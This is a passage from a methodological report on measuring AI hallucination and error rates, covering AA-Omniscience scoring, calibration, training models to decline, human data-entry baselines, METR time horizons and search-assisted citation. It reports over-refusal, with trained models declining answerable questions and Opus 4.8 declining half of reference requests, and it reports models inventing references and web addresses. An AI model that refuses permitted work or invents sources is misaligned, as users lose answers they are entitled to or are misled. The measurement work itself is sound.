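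Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty. A model that scores well with an open rubric can adjust its caution on request, but this may not predict how cautious it is when someone simply asks a question. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also do not include hedged replies, such as a guess clearly labelled as one. They ran each model with its default settings and did not equalise cost, so the table is a poor basis for ranking the models.

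### How AA-Omniscience defines a hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience, a quiz from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has a penalty of 1. Models answer from memory. At its launch, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company reports three figures for each model:

- Accuracy: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
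- Net score: the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to 100.
- Hallucination rate: the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Those questions include the ones it declined or answered only in part.

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, rather than by all questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers a harder version of the quiz from October 2026, gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The model must therefore have answered 68 − 46, or 22%, of the questions wrongly, and declined or partly answered the remaining 10%. Its hallucination rate is 22 divided by 32, or about 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be anywhere from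 65% to 73%.

Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of only 11%. From these two figures, it is possible to work out its other results and to see how the two models would compare under different penalties:

| Result | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly answered | 10% | 37% |
| Score with no penalty | 68 | 59 |
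| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 2 | 45 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | −130 | 18 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. The last two rows assume that the models would answer the same way under a heavier penalty. If the question included the penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 might decline more often and lose fewer points.

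A low hallucination rate can also mislead, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it is not among the three models with the highest net scores, the third of which is 46. It therefore answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, and declined or only partly answered at least about half. In September, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original quiz, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Kalai and colleagues note that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge has to judge each question separately.

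The net score can stay the same even when a model's behaviour changes. On the original quiz, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the net score did not change. The older model would have been slightly better for anyone to whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

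Some of the Claude results also combine two models. Anthropic's safety filters can pass a flagged question to a second model. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of tasks when it tested Claude Fable 5 on its full set of benchmarks. Most of those tasks were science questions, some of them from AA-Omniscience. The second model was Claude Opus 4.8, which declined half of the requests for references in the biomedical test.

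### Current scores

Net scores have risen quickly. At the launch in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best scored barely above zero. By spring 2026 the top score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. In September it was 44, for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Fable 5.1 one point behind. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48, both on a version of the quiz that is harder for most models.

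Much of the improvement comes from guessing less. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. But some models have raised their scores while guessing more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained seven points over Claude Opus 4.8 even though it answered more often when uncertain.

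Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after these results. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first on the company's Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. The index combines nine tests, including AA-Omniscience, so the total does not show how often the model guesses.

Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions, so developers could in principle have trained on them. There is little sign that publishing them has distorted the scores. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones.

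Hallucination rates from different sources may not measure the same thing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its blog post gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Later the same day, OpenAI changed that figure to 2% and lowered the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate. Artificial Analysis gave Astra a rate of 51%. A gap that large must come from different questions, a different definition or both, so comparing rates requires knowing what each one counts and what it divides by.

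### Calibration and discrimination

The answering rule works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right. That takes good calibration and discrimination (giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones), and a model can have either without the other.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right:

| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the 70 right answers | 70% | 99% |
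| Confidence in each of the 30 wrong answers | 70% | 95% |
| Score with a penalty of 1, answering above 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Score with a penalty of 3, answering above 75% | 0 | −20 |

Model H's confidence is 70% for every answer, and it is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. But with the same confidence throughout, it can only answer everything or decline everything. Model J is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 98%, and under a penalty of 3 it loses points by answering every question. But its confidence is always higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the tester accepts only answers with a confidence above 97%, Model J scores 70 whatever the penalty is, which no cut-off can achieve for Model H.

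Overconfidence is therefore easier to fix than poor discrimination. In practice, confidence never separates right answers from wrong ones this cleanly, and the tester has to choose the cut-off using one set of questions and check it on another. A common measure of discrimination is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model J scores 100% and Model H scores 50%, the same as chance.

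The same caution applies to the Princeton study's calibration scores. GPT-5.5 succeeded on about 80% of the airline tasks. A model with that success rate could score almost 1 by stating 80% confidence on every task, but the airline still wouldn't know which bookings to check.

For similar reasons, Kalai and colleagues object to the proposal in the benchmark paper "Humanity's Last Exam" to use calibration error as a measure of hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible error if it is always right. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed the benchmark, most models had calibration errors above 70% on it. Those figures show serious overconfidence, but not how much the models would invent if they were free to decline.

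### Training models to decline

Developers can build the same incentive into training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on medical exam questions with four possible answers and a fifth option, "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. The researchers varied the reward for declining, *r*. Answering has a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

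The test had about 100 questions, so each percentage point is roughly one question:

| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

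Neither model declined in the first row, as the rule predicts. A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so declining never has an advantage.

Granite's collapse in the last row also makes sense. With a reward of 0.3 for declining, a model that always declines scores 0.30 points per question. The mixture of answers and refusals that Granite gave in the row above would have scored 0.32, only 0.02 more, although Granite was right on about 71% of the questions it attempted in that row.

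Qwen avoided this, but it also over-refused, declining questions it could have answered. Before training, with the fifth option available, it answered 65% of the questions correctly and 27% wrongly. After training with the highest reward, it gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 fewer right ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the trained model scores no better than the original. With a penalty of 3, its score rises from about −17 to 17. Reporting only the drop in wrong answers would leave out the over-refusal.

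Granite almost never declined to answer open-ended mathematics problems. Reward training cut its wrong answers from 54% to 34% only by raising its correct answers from 46% to 66%, and it still declined none. To get refusals, Jha and colleagues first had the model imitate examples in which they had replaced some answers with "I don't know". When they replaced a random 30% of the answers, the model ended up answering 35% of the problems correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declining 39%.

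Choosing the examples more carefully worked less well. The researchers substituted refusals for the answers to questions the original model had got wrong, which should teach it its limits. The model then answered 21% of the problems correctly and 34% wrongly, and declined 44%. The researchers think it was already declining too often when the reward stage began, about 60% of the time, and never recovered. When they raised the reward for declining to zero, it declined 96% of the problems and solved 2%.

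Testers can check for over-refusal by rerunning the same questions with an instruction to guess when unsure. If accuracy jumps, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, the model was withholding answers it could have given. Some of the gain will be luck, especially on multiple-choice questions.

### From quizzes to lists and forms

A quiz like AA-Omniscience tests whether a model recognises the limits of its memory. A model filling in a form from a letter has to notice when the letter lacks a detail, which is a different skill. Quiz results are therefore a weak guide to how a model handles forms, and the few available comparisons support this.

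*AI model hallucination rates 2026*, by CodingFleet, a company that offers access to many models, compares AA-Omniscience with Vectara's test of whether summaries stay faithful to a supplied text. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher error rate than GPT-5.5 on Vectara's test (12.0% against 9.3%) but a better net score on AA-Omniscience at about that time (26 against 20). This is only one pair of models, and neither gap is large.

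In Harvey LAB-AA, a model prepares legal documents from supplied files, and an invented citation or other serious factual error reduces its score on a task to zero. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. Their predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were almost level on AA-Omniscience in September. But a pass on Harvey LAB-AA also requires meeting every other demand in the brief, so invented content may account for little of the difference in pass rates.

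Even within the quiz, the ranking depends on the subject, so someone choosing a model for medical forms should test it on those forms. At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

A test of whether a model declines to answer when it should needs some fields that the source text can't fill. The e-mails in Tenckhoff and colleagues' benchmark contained everything the forms required, so a model never had a good reason to leave a field blank. Suppose instead that a letter supplies eight of a form's ten values. One model fills in all ten fields, getting eight right and inventing the other two values. Another gives seven correct values and leaves three fields blank, one of them by mistake. If the tester marks only the eight fields that have a value in the key, the first model scores 100% and the second 88%. If correct values and justified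 blanks each score 1 point, mistaken blanks score 0 and invented values lose 3 points, the first model scores 2 and the second 9.

An ingredient list has no blank fields, so a model that is unsure about an item can simply leave it out, and the reader won't know. The score then needs a second penalty, *M*, for leaving out something that belongs. A model should list an item when its chance of belonging is above:

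*L* / (1 + *L* + *M*)

For a shopping list, both penalties might be 1, and the model should include anything that is more than one third likely to be in the recipe. For an allergen check, *M* should be much larger. If *M* is 8 and *L* stays at 1, the threshold drops to 10%, so the model should mention egg even when the pie probably doesn't contain any.

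## Comparing models with people on the same task

A model's error rate alone does not show whether the model is good enough for a job, because the people who do the job now also make mistakes. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task under stated conditions. Without one, it is easy to judge the model against perfect performance instead of what people achieve.

Frontier models often failed to copy a list of 200 to 500 measurements, but a careful typist might too. One who gets 1% of numbers wrong would produce a perfect list of 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300), if the errors were independent. The same typist could get it right every time by copying and pasting. Whether people beat models at this task therefore depends on the person and their tools.

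### What a fair baseline needs

People and models should work on the same items, with the same instructions, tools and marking. If people can search the source text, the model should be able to search it too. Strict marking also lowers people's scores, since a careful person might well write "United States" where the key has "American". Marking people against the same key shows how much of a model's shortfall comes from the key.

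METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. They know less about each task than an employee does about their own work, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need on the job.

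Whether a model outperforms people can depend on which people are chosen. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* reports that clerks' error rates in a vaccine trial in the Philippines took six to seven months to settle. A model that beats clerks in their first week might lose to the same clerks a year later. Time limits and pay also matter, since someone who earns a fixed fee per form has a reason to hurry.

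Ten clerks who average 95% could each be right on 95% of the items, or eight could be perfect and two right on only 75%. In the second case, an employer could fix the problem by retraining two people. The tester needs results from several people to tell these cases apart. Repeated attempts are as useful for people as for models, and each person has to do some items more than once for the tester to measure consistency. Unlike a model in a new conversation, a person may remember the first attempt, so the tester should leave a gap between attempts and change the order of the items.

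*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks for the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. It asks testers without a baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three developers against the whole standard, not just the part on human baselines, and found that the developers included many of the details inconsistently and left a few out altogether.

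*Quality of Data Entry* (Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen, 2012), a study of form reading, has a design that would suit language models. It put questionnaires from 200 patients through an automated form reader, entry by one person and double entry, then compared the share of correct numbers for each question and each form. Every method had the same forms, so an easy batch could not favour one of them.

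### How often people make mistakes in data entry

People occasionally fail at almost any task. In a March research note, METR (2026) mentions research suggesting a failure rate of 0.5% to 1% on trivial tasks. Rates in real data entry vary much more.

*Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports errors at four study sites. Staff there used double entry, in which someone types each form twice and software lists the differences. A supervisor then confirmed and corrected the errors. These are the rates before correction:

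| Site | Fields with an error | Participants with an error | Errors per affected participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangassa | 1.54% | 44.2% | 35 |
| Dioro | 2.12% | 44.2% | 33 |
| Gambissara | 0.015% | 7.9% | 1.7 |
| Madina Fall | 0.027% | 16.7% | 1.3 |

The error rate across all 5.5 million fields was 0.84%, but no site had a rate close to that. A model that got 0.5% of the fields wrong would beat the average but make far more errors than the staff at Gambissara or Madina Fall.

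The errors at Dangassa and Dioro were also heavily concentrated. More than half of the participants at Dangassa had no errors, although each had about 1,000 fields and independent errors at that rate would have given practically every participant at least one. A manager would need both the field rate and the participant rate to see that the problem lay in a limited set of records with 35 errors each.

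People's error rates also depend on the material. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms. The site in Brazil had the fewest entry errors, largely because few people there had some of the infections, so clerks could type zero in most of the fields. A human baseline from those forms would make people look more accurate than one from forms full of different numbers.

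Double entry works because two attempts rarely contain the same mistake. If two clerks each get 1% of the fields wrong, independently, they will both get the same field wrong about once in 10,000, and they will type the same wrong value even less often. They will disagree on about 2% of the fields, which someone then has to check against the paper form. The report on the worm trials cites earlier research in which double entry was far better than single entry, reading aloud or visual checking. It made no difference whether two people each typed the data once or one person typed it twice. The West African sites report an error rate of zero after correction, but that means only that no known disagreements remained. Double entry can't catch a mistake that both versions share or one that was already on the form.

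Retyping a form is also easier than finding a value in a long document. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a review of 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008, treats the two as separate methods. Filling in a form from a letter is closer to finding a value in a document, so the West African figures are too strict a standard for a model doing that task.

### How often people cite sources wrongly

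*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) defines a quotation error as a reference that doesn't support the claim it accompanies. Such a reference fails only the last of the four checks.

These errors were common long before language models. Jergas and Baethge's earlier review of 28 studies, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), estimated an error rate of 25.4%, with major errors at 11.9%. Estimates varied a lot between studies, and the lowest was 6.7%. Less than a sixth of the problems came from citing a paper for something it had taken from another paper.

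A later recalculation, *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, gives a lower figure of 14.5%, with a 95% range of 10.5% to 18.6%. Most of the difference arises because earlier studies often reported the number of errors per 100 references as a percentage, while the recalculation reports the percentage of statements that are wrong. Authors often cite the same reference for several statements. If 100 references support 166 statements and 24 of those statements are wrong, there are 24 errors per 100 references, but only 14.5% of the statements are wrong. The recalculation also covers only original research articles and applies one definition of an error throughout.

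An error rate of about one in seven cited statements is high for peer-reviewed work. This rate reflects whether the cited paper supports the claim, so it can't be compared with the 35.3% of references that models from 2026 invented in the biomedical test, which reflects whether the paper exists. A fair comparison would apply all four checks to people and models working on the same passages.

### How many items a comparison needs

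Small differences between people and models take a lot of data to detect. For two independent groups, the usual formula for the number of items in each is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For error rates of 2% and 3%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 items per group.

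| Error rates to tell apart | Items needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 130 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.3% | 39,000 |

At ten fields per form, 3,800 fields make up 380 forms. If a clerk needs two minutes per form, completing them all once takes nearly 13 hours.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors cluster. For lists of 13 ingredients with a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same list, the tester should multiply the number of items by 1 + 12 × 0.1, or 2.2, which gives about 8,400 ingredients, or 650 lists. The number of people also matters, because a tester who checks 3,800 fields from one clerk learns a lot about that clerk but almost nothing about clerks in general.

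Testing people and models on the same items can reduce the number of items needed when people and models tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose people get 2% wrong, the model gets 3% wrong, and both fail on the same 1%. The tester then needs about 2,350 items instead of 3,800. If the failures are unrelated, using the same items does not reduce the number needed.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

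Longer tasks need a different comparison, because people and models may both fail them often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures a task's length by how long people take to do it. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five. The model itself usually works for much less time than either horizon.

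METR fits this curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

In this formula, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The flatter the curve, the further the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |
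| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 70 minutes | 10% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and predate a change in METR's set of tasks. They are also imprecise. A January post on the measure's limits (METR, 2026) gives a 95% range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the model's 50% horizon.

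A model's success rate on individual tasks as long as its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

These tasks have since become too easy for frontier models. In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models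 still did worse than people on tasks that call for judgement.

Time horizons are weak evidence about routine office work. Nearly all METR's tasks involve software, and in January METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times lower. The time a short task takes people is also a poor guide to its difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models. Many ordinary forms and lists take people that long.

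### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success rates fall as tasks get longer. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got, its success rate halves with every additional 50% horizon, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that can complete one day's work half the time will complete two days' work only a quarter of the time.

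Under this model, the horizon for any success rate *p* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln *p* ÷ ln 0.5. The multiplier is 0.32 (about a third) for 80% success and 0.0145 (about one seventieth) for 99%. A language model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would reach 80% on tasks of just under four hours and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 25% of its 50% horizon, close enough to the predicted 32% for noise to explain the gap. The later models' ratios of 9% and 10% look much worse for the theory, but the 80% horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. In METR's March note, changing Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed on tasks under 15 minutes cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve. The version of the fit that best predicted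 results on unseen tasks uses the same steepness for every model. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 19%.

Estimates of the 99% horizon are too far apart to be very informative. For Opus 4.6, the constant-hazard model gives about ten minutes, while METR's standard curve, extended to that level, gives about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It said in a January post that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

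### Whether people's success falls more slowly

People's success rate falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts. In METR's original data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would leave them with 25% at three hours and 0.4% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. (Ord gives 6.25% for 12 hours, which is the model's prediction for six.)

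In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard for models too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, the shape, which is 1 if the risk of failure stays constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The shape was about 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people. If people and models had the same 50% horizon, people would therefore do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

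OpenAI's internal figures also show success falling more slowly with task length than a constant hazard predicts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, so the second figure would be about 21%.

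These results don't prove that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success per hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance per hour. The risk of failure is constant within each task. Average success is 70% at one hour and 53% at two hours, whereas squaring 70% gives 49%. At four hours it is 36%, whereas squaring 53% gives 28%. The average falls more slowly than squaring predicts because the easy tasks keep it up. Ord pointed out in 2025 that mixing people of different ability would have the same effect on the human curve.

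*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations, and tries to separate them using repeated runs. In the example, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 53% of the time, the average of 81% and 25%. A single run of a two-hour task has the same success rate, as it does whenever the risk is constant within each task. If two one-hour runs both succeed more often than a single two-hour run does, the risk rises within tasks, and if less often, it falls.

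Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. For five frontier models in the original data, the evidence pointed to a rising risk, as one would expect if mistakes build up. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which these data cannot confirm. Zhao adds that a task's difficulty for a model may simply grow faster than the time people need for it. The constant hazard is therefore still a useful rule of thumb, but a poor basis for promising 99% success.

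### How uncertain the human times are

METR has little data for the human side of its comparison. Nguyen and Fithian note that about four people typically attempted each task, and that 29% of tasks have no valid human time, only an expert's estimate. Data are scarcest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) released its enlarged task set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to the March note, about 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four.

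METR averages only people's successful attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for the failures raised models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress barely changed in any version, so the trend is much more reliable than any single comparison between a model and a person.

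Even if human completion times were measured perfectly, "80% success" could refer to a task of average difficulty or to one picked at random. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty that takes people 21 minutes. For a task picked at random, the length had to be under a minute, because some short tasks are very hard for models. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar analysis had given 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. Someone deciding what to delegate needs the figure for a random task, which is also harder to estimate.

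### Whether people and models make different kinds of error

People are often said to misspell, skip and misquote, while models supply complete and plausible falsehoods. The best evidence for this comes from references. Authors typically err by citing a real paper for something it doesn't say. Models in the biomedical test more often invented a paper, with a plausible journal and year. Even before ChatGPT, some published references had no match in the indexes, but many of those works were real.

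The contrast is weaker in lists and forms, where models also leave things out. Chatbots omitted ingredients from meal plans for kidney patients, and two Gemini models overlooked allergies in patients' records. People also make errors that look normal. If a clerk types an age of 52 instead of 25, a reader would see nothing wrong, just as with the model that changed "15 to 35" to "25 to 35". A major quotation error is also a plausible falsehood, and it is harder to catch than an invented paper because searching for the title won't expose it.

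These observations come from different tasks, so we can't tell from them how large the difference is. A direct test would give people and models the same letters and forms, then count omitted, misplaced, changed and invented values separately. It should include some fields that the letters don't cover, to see whether people leave them blank more often than models do.

### Which errors are easier to manage

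Models do not have to be perfect to be worth using for routine work. People make mistakes in up to 2% of fields at some sites and misrepresent perhaps one source in seven. Epoch AI puts their success rate on the simple computer tasks in OSWorld at about 73%, with a median time of 112 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of those tasks in all three attempts, so its average success rate must be at least that high, and newer models may well have overtaken people. The unclear instructions that lowered models' scores may have lowered people's as well. Models are also faster, and a tester can run one 300 times on the same form, which would be impractical with a person.

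Human errors are nevertheless easier to plan for. In the Philippine trial, the organisers learned which forms caused the most trouble, including those for hospital admissions and serious adverse events. They considered dropping double entry after a year but kept it. Model errors also have patterns, such as citing the correct first author with invented coauthors, but an unannounced update can change them.

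People's errors are also easier to correct, because a person's second attempt is likely to expose a slip in the first. A model can make the same mistake in every run, as Gemma did with the egg. Two matching answers from one model are therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than matching entries from two clerks.

People and models differ most clearly in whether they can be held responsible for mistakes. An employer can retrain a careless clerk, and the clerk can explain what happened. Nobody can fine a model or bar it from practice, so courts sanction lawyers who rely on one, and arXiv bans authors who do the same.

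## Reducing errors with search, checks and repeated runs

People responsible for a model's mistakes can prevent some of them. The easiest step is to let the model look things up. Checks by ordinary software, repeated runs and human review can then catch some of the remaining mistakes.

### References with search switched on

Most tests of invented references make models answer from memory. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, instead tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. They gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for references in BibTeX, a text format with separate fields for the authors, year, pages and so on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every field. Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of paper:

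| Papers | All three models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, from 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% |
| Rarely cited | 82.0% | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% |
| Recent, from 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% |

Most errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the fields and invented only 1.8%. But the marking of the author field was lenient, since only the first author's surname had to match. When the researchers required every surname to match, accuracy on that field fell from 90.7% to 79.6%.

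The models searched for 97.4% of the references, so failing to search explains few of the errors. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a model often finds the right paper and then writes its details from memory instead of copying them. This would explain why the models did best on popular papers, and why accuracy on page numbers, which are hard to guess, fell from 93.2% for popular papers to 41.4% for recent ones.

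The researchers couldn't observe how the models use search results, because the companies' services don't show it. Search engines may also cover new papers poorly. GPT-5's accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for papers from 2025 to 34.6% for papers from 2026, although its training data ended before either group was published. Gemini's accuracy fell much less on recent papers, which suggests that better search can prevent much of the drop.

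### Letting software copy the record

In Rao and Callison-Burch's two-stage method, the model first writes a reference. A program then fetches the official record from a bibliographic database and checks that the titles are similar, and the model revises its reference field by field. This raised the share of correct fields to 91.5% and the share of fully correct references to 78.3%. The revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct.

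GPT-5 and Claude improved less when they had to search, look up the record and write the reference in a single stage, and they introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct fields. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two-stage program started from the web address or DOI in the test's own data, while the single-stage models had to find these themselves. A user who knows only a title would probably gain less from the two-stage version than the test suggests.

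Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, kept the model from writing the reference at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". It then either wrote the reference itself or gave a program the code of the database record to copy. These are averages over three experiments:

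| Result | Web search, model writes | Database search, model writes | Database search, program copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every field | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Right paper, details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

With web search alone, the model sometimes replaced unfamiliar names with more common ones, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". Copying removed all such errors but can't help when the model picks the wrong paper, which happened about equally often in all three set-ups. These mistakes occurred largely because some descriptions fitted several papers. In normal use, the model could ask the user which one they meant. All the test papers came from the database, so the results would be worse for papers outside it.

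### Invented web addresses

Models that search the web can also invent the addresses of their sources. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the addresses that ten systems cited in answers to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% didn't open. The researchers counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this rule, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their addresses, though some of these may be real pages that the archive missed.

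Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's equivalent was only 3.5%, so long reports don't have to contain many invented addresses.

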